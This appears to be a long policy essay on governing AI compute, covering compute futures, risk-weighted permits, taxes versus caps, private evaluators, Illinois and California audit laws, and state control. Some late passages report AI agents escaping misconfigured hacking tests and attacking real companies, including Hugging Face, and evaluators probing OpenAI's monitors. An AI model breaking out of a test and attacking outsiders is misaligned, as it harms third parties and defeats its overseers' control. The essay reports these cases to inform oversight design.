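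CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC told it that the contracts raised novel or complex issues and that the review would take another 45 days, until 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained that his contracts faced a long review while the prediction market Kalshi was offering something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi had launched contracts on the rental prices of three Nvidia chips on 14 July (Smalera, 2026, *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*). The CFTC's questions drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

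The review was then delayed again when CME agreed, in a letter of 4 November, to wait another 60 days, provided that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) reports this agreement and cites a Financial Times report that trading will begin in early 2027 at the soonest. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the same date from the same report. Sixty days from the old deadline would be 8 January. In mid-November CME's contracts had neither approval nor a launch date, and the CFTC planned more meetings with the companies that make the indexes.

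The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the CFTC that without an American market, traders might set prices offshore. That may happen, but an index that a few suppliers could move would be unreliable wherever people traded on it. The delay also complicates the general case for markets, because companies have rented chips for years without producing a public price that a regulator trusts, and they may need a regulator's help to produce one.

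### A market with few sellers

Prices work best when no single seller can set them. *AI Token Futures Market* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 80% and compares its influence with that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. During the shortage of 2023, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, and some buyers hoarded chips. High prices do attract competitors, such as Google with its own chips, but those chips took years to design, and few companies can afford to do the same.

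A different problem in the cloud market is that some of the largest sellers of compute also build AI models. Jack Corrigan argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) that control over computing infrastructure helps incumbents pick the winners and losers in AI. A start-up willing to pay the market rate may still get no chips because their owner sees it as a rival.

Corrigan's historical example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Its laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept them off the market because they might hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its patents for free, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Corrigan wants today's government to increase competition among compute providers. Supporters of markets can easily accept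 this, since antitrust law prohibits companies from excluding rivals but leaves everyone free to choose what to build.

However, more competition would make compute harder to govern in other ways. If hundreds of small providers rented out chips, the price would be more trustworthy, but a suspicious customer rejected by one provider could try many others.

Even with many sellers, bidding favours the buyer with the most money, who may not have the best use for the chips. A university group that studies how to make models safer can easily lose to a well-funded advertising company. A government can help by giving researchers money to rent chips, which leaves the market in place.

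A more serious limitation is that customers' bids don't reflect the harm their use may do to others. The owner of an H100 charges $2.35 an hour whether the customer is designing a vaccine or writing malware, and even a perfect futures market would leave out that harm. Prices are a good way to decide who gets compute, but not to judge whether the use is safe. A cloud company can refuse a dangerous customer, but it has to base that decision on something other than price.

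### How tradable permits would work

Tradable permits are an attempt to put the danger into the price. The model is the European Union's carbon market, where companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the authorities limit the number of permits. In February 2026, Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed something similar for large training runs. It would work as follows:

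1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and related signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs over some period.
2. The regulator auctions permits up to the cap. Each permit covers a fixed amount of compute.
3. Independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards and how easily people could misuse its models. Their findings determine a risk multiplier. A developer must hold permits equal to its compute times its multiplier.
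4. Developers trade permits with one another.
5. The regulator audits developers at random, and penalties escalate.

The regulator only has to judge how safe each developer has become, and can leave the developer to find the cheapest way to get there. Developers who can become safer cheaply will do more, and those who can't will buy permits or train less. A detailed rule book that demanded the same safeguards from everybody would not allow for these differences and would go out of date. Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditing and testing in countries that can't currently afford them.

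The penalties can deter cheating even if the regulator doesn't catch everyone. If cheating saves a developer $30 million and audits catch one cheat in five, a developer that cares only about expected profit will comply if the penalty is more than $150 million.

### An example with two laboratories

Suppose the cap is 12 permits, and two laboratories have each bought six at auction. Lab A wants to use six units of compute and has a multiplier of 1, so it needs six permits. Lab B wants to use five units, but it has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it needs ten. Together they need 16 permits, four more than the cap allows.

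With its six permits, B can use only three units. To use all five, it can buy four more permits from A at $20 million each, for $80 million. Or it can spend $30 million on safeguards that reduce its multiplier to 1.2. It then needs 5 × 1.2 = 6 permits, which it already has, and total demand is exactly 12. B will choose the safeguards because they save it $50 million, and it would choose them at any permit price above $7.5 million.

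| What B does | Compute used by A | Compute used by B | Permits used | True risk-weighted compute | Extra cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 12 | 12 | $0 |
| Buys four permits from A | 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 | $80m |
| Improves its safeguards | 6 | 5 | 12 | 12 | $30m |
| Gets a lenient score | 6 | 5 | 12 | 16 | $0 |

The scheme caps compute weighted by risk, so the actual amount of computing can change a great deal. The two labs use seven units between them if A sells four permits, and eleven if B improves its safeguards. Someone who likes AI progress will see this as the main attraction, because the labs can train more as they become safer. But it also means a mistake in the multiplier allows both more compute and more danger.

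The last row shows how this defeats the scheme. Suppose an evaluator gives B a multiplier of 1.2 although B has improved nothing and its true multiplier is still 2. B now uses all five units with its six permits. The official total is 12, but the true total is 6 + 10 = 16, a third above the cap. B has also saved the $30 million it would have spent on safeguards, so it has a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator, especially if B pays the evaluator. Auditors who check chips and electricity bills will find nothing wrong, because B reported its compute honestly. If A paid for real safeguards to earn its multiplier of 1, it is now at a disadvantage to B.

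### Permits and taxes with other aims

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a limit on the compute that AI companies use to run finished models. The aim is to reduce energy use and leave more room for academics and small firms, rather than to guard against dangerous models. The paper estimates that running OpenAI's models takes about 10^27 operations a year, roughly as many as training a state-of-the-art model. Under this system, companies could profit by answering questions with fewer operations.

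Christoph's scheme would constrain a dangerous training run but not a harmless chatbot with a billion users, while Bornstein and Bedi's would constrain the chatbot. Bornstein and Bedi think weakening the biggest companies' hold on the industry would also ease worries about who controls very powerful AI. They may be right, but a more efficient model isn't necessarily safer. A model that can plan a cyberattack in half as many operations is at least as dangerous.

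Their survey of existing carbon markets also shows that the initial allocation of permits matters a great deal. Many governments give permits away. Under "grandfathering", a company receives a fraction of its past emissions, so a developer that used 100 units of compute might receive 90. A new company would receive nothing because it has no past use, even though the policy is meant to help small firms. Under "benchmarking", a company receives permits in proportion to its output, at a rate based on efficient producers. This is fairer to newcomers, but the number of permits rises with output. That may be acceptable if the goal is cleaner steel, but it would be a bad design if training becomes dangerous above some total amount.

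Other economists are interested in permits and taxes as ways to share the gains from AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey how state-issued compute permits and compute taxes could do this if AI replaces most human labour. They expect a growing share of income to go to owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. A tax on compute could then be good policy even if AI were perfectly safe.

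The size of a tax matters as much as its aim. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to cut pollution. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so the tax would add about 6.5 cents to an hourly rent of $2.35, or less than 3%. Rents rose by ten times that amount between October 2025 and March 2026 while chips remained scarce. A tax this small might encourage companies to save electricity, but it would hardly affect whether anyone trained a frontier model.

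### When a cap beats a tax

A tax on risky compute would charge developers for the risk without requiring permits. If the regulator knew exactly how much developers valued compute, it could limit them to 12 units either by setting the right tax or by issuing 12 permits. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice matters when the regulator is uncertain. If it misjudges demand, a tax leads developers to use more or less compute than it intended, while a cap makes permits cost more or less than it expected.

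Suppose the regulator believes that the twelfth unit of risk-weighted compute is worth $20 million to developers and does $20 million of harm. Each further unit is worth $2 million less to them than the one before. The regulator can either cap compute at 12 units or charge a tax of $20 million a unit. A better training method then makes every unit worth $12 million more to developers. They expand to 18 units under the tax but stay at 12 under the cap, where the price of a permit rises to $32 million.

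If every additional unit still does $20 million of harm, the right amount is 18 units, which is what the tax produces, and the cap has prevented $36 million of net benefit. But if each additional unit does $10 million more harm than the one before, the right amount is 13. The cap is then off by one unit and the tax by five, and the tax leaves society $144 million worse off than the cap.

Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

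Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls, b is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about value. The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. In the example c is 2, so the tax and the cap are equally good when b is also 2.

For AI, the choice between a tax and a cap depends on how steeply harm rises as training runs get larger. If large models mostly cause more of the same trouble, such as spam and electricity use, harm rises slowly and a tax is better. If a training run of some size beyond today's could produce a model that causes a catastrophe, harm rises very steeply at that size and a cap is better. But the cap has to be below that size, which nobody knows. A cap in the wrong place may stop useful work or permit the catastrophe.

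The basic formula also assumes that the regulator's errors about value and harm are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI. A breakthrough that makes a model better at writing software will probably also make it better at breaking into computers. If compute becomes more valuable and more dangerous together, a tax lets developers use more of it just as the danger rises, which favours a cap.

### How far the carbon comparison goes

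Europe's carbon market opened in 2005 with too many permits. The price crashed, and critics declared the market a failure. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph notes that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, although other policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, also contributed. If the regulator in the two-lab example made the same mistake and issued 20 permits when the labs wanted 16, permits would be nearly worthless and B would have no reason to spend $30 million on safeguards.

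The surplus might not last, though, because compute is growing so fast. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for frontier models doubles every six months. At that rate, demand for 16 permits would pass 20 in about two months and reach 64 within a year. The regulator would then be under strong pressure to issue more, even though better algorithms would let holders do more with each permit.

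Christoph worries that developers could split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. A developer could train a model, stop, and later continue from the saved weights as if starting a new run. The regulator could respond by adding up all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors, but it would need good records of where each model came from. A factory can't do the equivalent, because splitting its smoke between two smaller chimneys doesn't reduce the total emitted.

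Developers might also move abroad, as factories sometimes do to escape carbon prices. Bornstein and Bedi explain that governments give away permits partly to prevent this, which economists call carbon leakage. Moving could be even more attractive for AI developers, because they can train a model in another country and sell access to it at home over the internet. Export controls on chips would leave developers with fewer places to go. A government could also require permits for every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it, but would have to rely on foreign records or inspectors.

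Trading is safer for carbon than for compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever factory emits it, so it doesn't matter who holds the permits. But twelve small training runs are unlikely to be as dangerous as one run twelve times as large. If lab A buys all of B's permits and trains a single model, the total is still 12 units, but the model may pose a danger that the regulator meant to prevent. The regulator could also limit the size of each run, but that would be an ordinary command rather than a market.

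Christoph himself says that compute is not harm, and this is where the comparison is weakest. A power company can measure its emissions or calculate them from the fuel it burns. In a compute market, the regulator can count operations almost as well, but has to rely on the multiplier to link them to harm. Evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to judge a new run by the developer's safeguards and previous models, and perhaps correct the score afterwards. They may be able to say with some confidence that one developer is more careful than another, but it is much harder to say whether lab B deserves a 1.2 or a 1.5. At $20 million a permit, that difference is worth $30 million to B.

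## The case for competing private evaluators

In the permit example, one evaluator's lenient score for lab B was enough to defeat the cap. That could be a reason for the state to do the scoring itself. Supporters of private evaluators would rather have the state license several firms to do it, let them compete for work, and shut down the ones that do it badly.

### How a regulatory market works

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that existing AI rules have a technical gap and a democratic one. Anthropic would have to buy oversight under their scheme. The technical gap is that legislators cannot write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI, so they ask for systems that are "fair" or "robust" and hope that industry standards bodies will work out the details. This creates the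 democratic gap, because engineers, mostly employed by the companies that will adopt the standards, end up deciding political questions such as what counts as bias. The public can't easily check their work. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

They would divide the work differently:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
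2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps checking the results, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor. It could write requirements, monitor a company's systems continuously and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.

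Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company (one that attacks a model to find its weaknesses). A group of experts then judges the companies that apply for a license against a general principle. A company's methods must give high confidence that determined attackers could not get a model to help them produce certain toxins. At first the experts decide case by case what "high confidence" means, and they make the test more precise as they learn.

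The main attraction of a regulatory market is that people could make money by inventing better oversight. An engineer who knows how to find dangerous flaws in a model can currently work for a developer or accept a lower salary from the government. In a regulatory market she could start a company, and investors could back several such companies with different methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes panels of people, like juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, so a developer can enter several markets by satisfying one regulator they all license, without the countries having to agree on a common rule.

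Hadfield and Clark also expect supervision to become easier, because a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. This is a good argument for AI in hiring or banking but not for frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them. They themselves say that two or three developers would hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence sets the level of protection. This works only if the government can tell good regulation from bad. It can count crashes for self-driving cars, but everyone hopes there will be no biological weapons attacks to count, and a careless regulator may have as clean a record as a careful one for years. The government then has to judge the regulators' methods, which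 takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical staff and money to pay them.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort when someone else misused its model.

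Dean Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster cheats people over the phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks AI will support so many activities that making developers pay for every misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation in general. The liability protection he proposes would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped from a secure environment inside the company and harmed outsiders. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as protecting developers only when an incident causes less than $500 million of property damage.

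Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball proposes to deter this with a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

Suppose legal protection is worth $200 million to a developer, and a lax certifier would save it $20 million compared with a strict one. The developer will choose the strict one only if it thinks the lax one has more than a 10% chance of losing its licence. Ball wants the penalty to be blunt so that the commission uses it only for serious misconduct. But the more reluctant the commission is to use it, the less it deters. The commission would be most reluctant if one certifier covered most developers, because revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

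Victims would bear some of the cost. If a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find or have no money. Also, if courts rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, few developers will accept a yearly audit in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

### When developers choose their own judge

Under both proposals, the developer chooses its overseer. Competition usually improves a product because customers want a good one, but a developer may prefer an overseer that asks for little and finds no problems. Evaluators could become lenient even without bribery, because test results are often ambiguous and an evaluator with four equal clients knows that an unwelcome interpretation could cost it a quarter of its income.

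Other pressures favor strict evaluation. Ball expects developers to care about their reputation with corporate customers, who may want a certificate from an evaluator known to be strict. Hadfield and Clark add that evaluators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat. Which pressures are stronger is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from factories.

Large polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with that regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement, in which a plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rest got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated the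 measurements at a random sample of these plants (back-checks). In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what their clients wanted. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because more honest reports made owners expect the regulator to act against them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

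Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful when they didn't depend on the plant for their fee, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the people. However, the experiment introduced random assignment, the payments and the back-checks together, so it can't separate their effects.

The result counts against any scheme in which developers choose and pay their evaluators, but the remedy may be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can check a smoke reading by repeating the measurement, whereas two competent teams can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Random assignment also requires several capable evaluators, and few organisations can test a frontier model well.

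The reform also removed the plants' choice of auditor, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal and Ball's both preserve. A government could keep competition without that choice by licensing several evaluators, assigning them to developers at random, and giving more work to those whose findings hold up in a back-check. Evaluators would then compete to satisfy the government. But developers could not leave a slow or incompetent evaluator, so they would lose a protection that customers normally have in a market.

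Credit-rating agencies are a better-known warning. Banks that sold mortgage securities before 2008 chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark put more weight on the government's failure, since the law had deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and no official body formally supervised them. They think a regulatory market with real oversight could avoid this.

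The credit ratings are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because many investors who earned nothing from issuing ratings also misjudged house prices. But the rating industry resembled frontier AI in that a few banks supplied much of the business, so an agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of money.

### How to pay evaluators to look hard

Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke, but AI evaluators must also keep inventing tests because each generation of models can do new things. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to find what kind of government payment would make investing in new tests worthwhile.

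In the model, a private regulator moves first. It can invest in good tests, which leaves it with a loss of 1 before any government payment, or it can save the money and break even. In the main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. AI companies see how good the regulator is and then choose to always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is good.

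The companies race in pairs for a valuable prize. An unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. With no effective regulator, two safe companies can each expect a payoff of 49 and two unsafe ones 30, so both would be better off if both were safe. But a safe company with an unsafe rival usually loses the race and ends up with −1, so neither wants to be the only safe one. Bova and colleagues call situations like this the "dilemma zone". A good regulator can get the companies out of this zone by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed.

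They discuss three ways for the government to pay regulators:

- A flat payment goes to every regulator.
- A bounty goes to a regulator that catches an unsafe company.
- A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company it should have caught.

The table below shows what regulators earn when the payment is 1.2. Each cell lists a good regulator's earnings first and a poor regulator's second.

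| How the companies behave | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The flat payment fails because a poor regulator always earns more than a good one. The bounty, under which the government pays only for results, fails because companies react to the regulator. When a good regulator arrives, they behave, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover what it spent on tests. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations. Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system that rewards evaluators for uncovering bad behaviour could have the same effect.

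The vigilant payment rewards good regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour even when they catch nobody. In the last row of the table, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a poor one nothing. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers and occasionally tried a different strategy. Under the bounty, almost all the regulators ended up poor and the companies unsafe. Under the vigilant payment, many regulators invested and unsafe behaviour became less common. It didn't disappear, because once companies are always safe, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and some companies take advantage.

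All of this depends on the government discovering what the regulators missed, which it always does in the model. Suppose it discovers only a fraction q of the misses. With a payment of 1.2, a poor regulator facing the companies in the last row expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − q), so good tests are worthwhile only if q is above five sixths. If the government found one miss in four, it would have to pay more than 4 to make good tests worthwhile. The back-checks in Gujarat were a way of finding such misses, and an AI scheme would need something similar.

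The model also leaves out the main objection to regulatory markets, because it matches companies with regulators and doesn't let them choose their own. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more for a favourable evaluation, but they leave capture and collusion to future work. Their result therefore shows how a government could motivate evaluators it assigns and pays, but not that the same payment would keep an evaluator honest if the developer could replace it.

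Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The government makes every company in the dilemma zone safe, which the market does not. But it slows companies even when taking the risk would be better for society, while private regulators stop investing if they can't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this as a large advantage for the market. The advantage depends on the basic model's measure of social good, which is the sum of the companies' own payoffs. On that measure, a 50% chance of disaster is worth taking if it makes development four times as fast. When they add large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation stops being an important concern, and the market loses much of its advantage.

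### What the state laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm briefing, the audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditors must have expertise in AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law, SB 315, has detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

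According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with that part, and Skadden says the auditor must also assess internal controls. The audit can catch a company that promises to test for biological dangers and then skips the tests. It is less useful against a company that promises little, because developers write their own frameworks. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would set the standard instead.

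Carahsoft, a government technology contractor, summarises the remaining terms. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to state officials. Before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* had described a narrower requirement, under which the public would get summaries and only regulators would get redacted reports. A summary alone may give the auditor's conclusion without the reasons for it. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the larger fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

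The rule on financial interests doesn't remove the conflict that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because an auditor who owns no shares in a developer still wants the fee for next year's audit.

California instead regulates who may act as an auditor. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers. The state can investigate them and remove them from the register for violations. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

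The legislature weakened one safeguard. An early draft would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, though it also bars auditors with a financial or business relationship likely to impair their independence.

The second law, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in judging AI risks. The idea is close to Ball's. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the source of the bill as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. But the final law lacks his main incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption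 that they had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the law as passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The legislature also dropped a state commission, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that would have set minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems.

The rest of SB 813 is voluntary. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the law gives the organisations no right to see a model. A developer may pay its assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different assessor next time. The organisations must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence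 Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for recognising organisations.

Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but doesn't set the safety outcomes it should measure. In California, the state vets auditors, but hiring one is voluntary. A regulatory market would combine mandatory audits with vetted auditors and add public safety targets. An auditor that lost its place on California's register would lose business there, which is the closest either state comes to the threat of revocation that Hadfield and Clark propose.

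### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier developers would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit his own company to do the same.

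Embedded evaluators could see much more than testers who get a finished model for a week. They could watch a training run as it happened, read internal test results and ask engineers about them. But evaluators who share an office with the people they are judging may grow to like them, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually ask them to leave. The value of this arrangement therefore depends heavily on the contract. To judge whether a developer had kept its pledge, the public would need to know who the evaluators were, what they could access, and whether they could publish criticism over the company's objections.

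METR's work with OpenAI shows how these terms can affect what the public learns. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's public report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers can allow for it, but they can't know whether it affected what METR wrote.

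OpenAI gave outsiders more access after the Hugging Face attack. METR counted the messages among OpenAI's agents, which it could hardly have done without the company's records. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research search its monitors for weaknesses. This access doesn't show that OpenAI has given anyone the permanent place inside the company that Altman promised. An evaluator with a standing right to repeat its tests could have checked OpenAI's repairs, which went unverified.

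The arrangements compare as follows, with the Gujarat reform for contrast.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator examines | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the law's framework rules, and internal controls | The developer must publish at least a summary |
| California | The developer, from a state register after 2028 | The developer | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer, which receives the report |
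| Embedded evaluators | The developer, under a voluntary pledge | Set by private agreement | Work inside the company | Set by private agreement |
| METR's test of GPT-5 | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| Gujarat reform | Random assignment | A central fund | Emissions | The state regulator received the report |

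Only the Gujarat reform took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the company being audited. METR avoids the payment problem but still depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes its findings can withhold the next model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers in Illinois must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. This may help a little, because the public would have a better chance of noticing if a company stopped inviting a critical evaluator.

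### When a test harms outsiders

Evaluators can also cause damage themselves. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills for developers, was involved in several of the badly configured tests of 2026, in which AI models broke into real companies. In a hacking test, the tester usually builds an imitation company network and tells the model to break into it. If the tester accidentally leaves a route to the internet open, the model may attack a real company instead.

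Developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. But an outside firm that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with several models, and it adds another organisation that has to get the security right.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A tester who gives a skilled hacking agent the tools it needs and tells it to break into a network can easily foresee that it might break into the wrong one. Reasonable precautions would include blocking internet traffic by default, using addresses that no real company can own, and having someone watch the test and stop it if necessary. Some of these precautions make the test less realistic. A model that normally downloads software from the internet may do worse without internet access, so the tester could underestimate its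 abilities. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the necessary software into the closed network beforehand.

The developer supplies the model and the evaluator often builds the test network, so each can assume that the other has checked the network's outside connections. Their contract should settle who watches the test, who can stop it and who warns the people harmed if the model escapes, but those people are not party to the contract. If developers choose evaluators for speed and price, an evaluator that spends a week checking its network may lose work to one that doesn't, even though the harm from an escape would fall partly on outsiders.

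A licence could require proper containment whatever the developer preferred. California has made a small start with SB 813, which, according to CalMatters, requires officials to consider lapses in cybersecurity when they write the rules for suspending a verification organisation. But recognition is voluntary, and the law defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking skills would probably not count. Ball would leave developers liable if a model escaped during their own use of it, but he does not say in his proposal who would pay if it escaped from an outside evaluator's network.

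These failures can also reduce testing. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, so for a while no independent evaluator was testing the skill that had just caused the damage.

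## The case for state control of computing power

A developer whose model does badly in an evaluation can still train a bigger one if it can pay for the chips. An Illinois auditor may report that a company broke its own safety rules, but can't shut down its data centre. People who want state control of computing power think somebody should be able to shut down a data centre, and that only a government can do it properly.

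### Why a state

An auction gives chips to whoever pays most. Suppose a reckless developer would pay $3 billion for a cluster and a careful one $2 billion, and the reckless developer's training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected loss is $10 billion, but the reckless developer still wins because the people who would bear that loss aren't bidding. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the article calls for a public authority that can stop a dangerous activity before it starts.

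A suspicious customer turned away by one private chip owner can try another, but a state can forbid all of them to serve that customer and punish those that disobey. States also keep secrets better than most companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that no AI company had then reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs. Companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, which are meant to stop foreign governments. If the danger is global, somebody also has to negotiate with other countries. An American company that stops training can't make a Chinese company stop, and it can't sign a treaty or send inspectors abroad.

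These are good reasons for giving the state a veto over the most dangerous training runs, but much weaker reasons for letting it decide who gets the rest of the computing power. A government is better than a company at forbidding things, but not necessarily at judging whether a hospital or a film studio has more use for a thousand GPU-hours.

"State control" can mean four quite different things, and most of them would not stop a dangerous run by a domestic company.

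| Instrument | What the state does | Example | Could it stop a dangerous run at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Forbids sales of chips to certain foreign buyers | American limits on sales to China | No |
| Licensing | Makes developers get approval for very large runs | Belfield's proposal | Yes |
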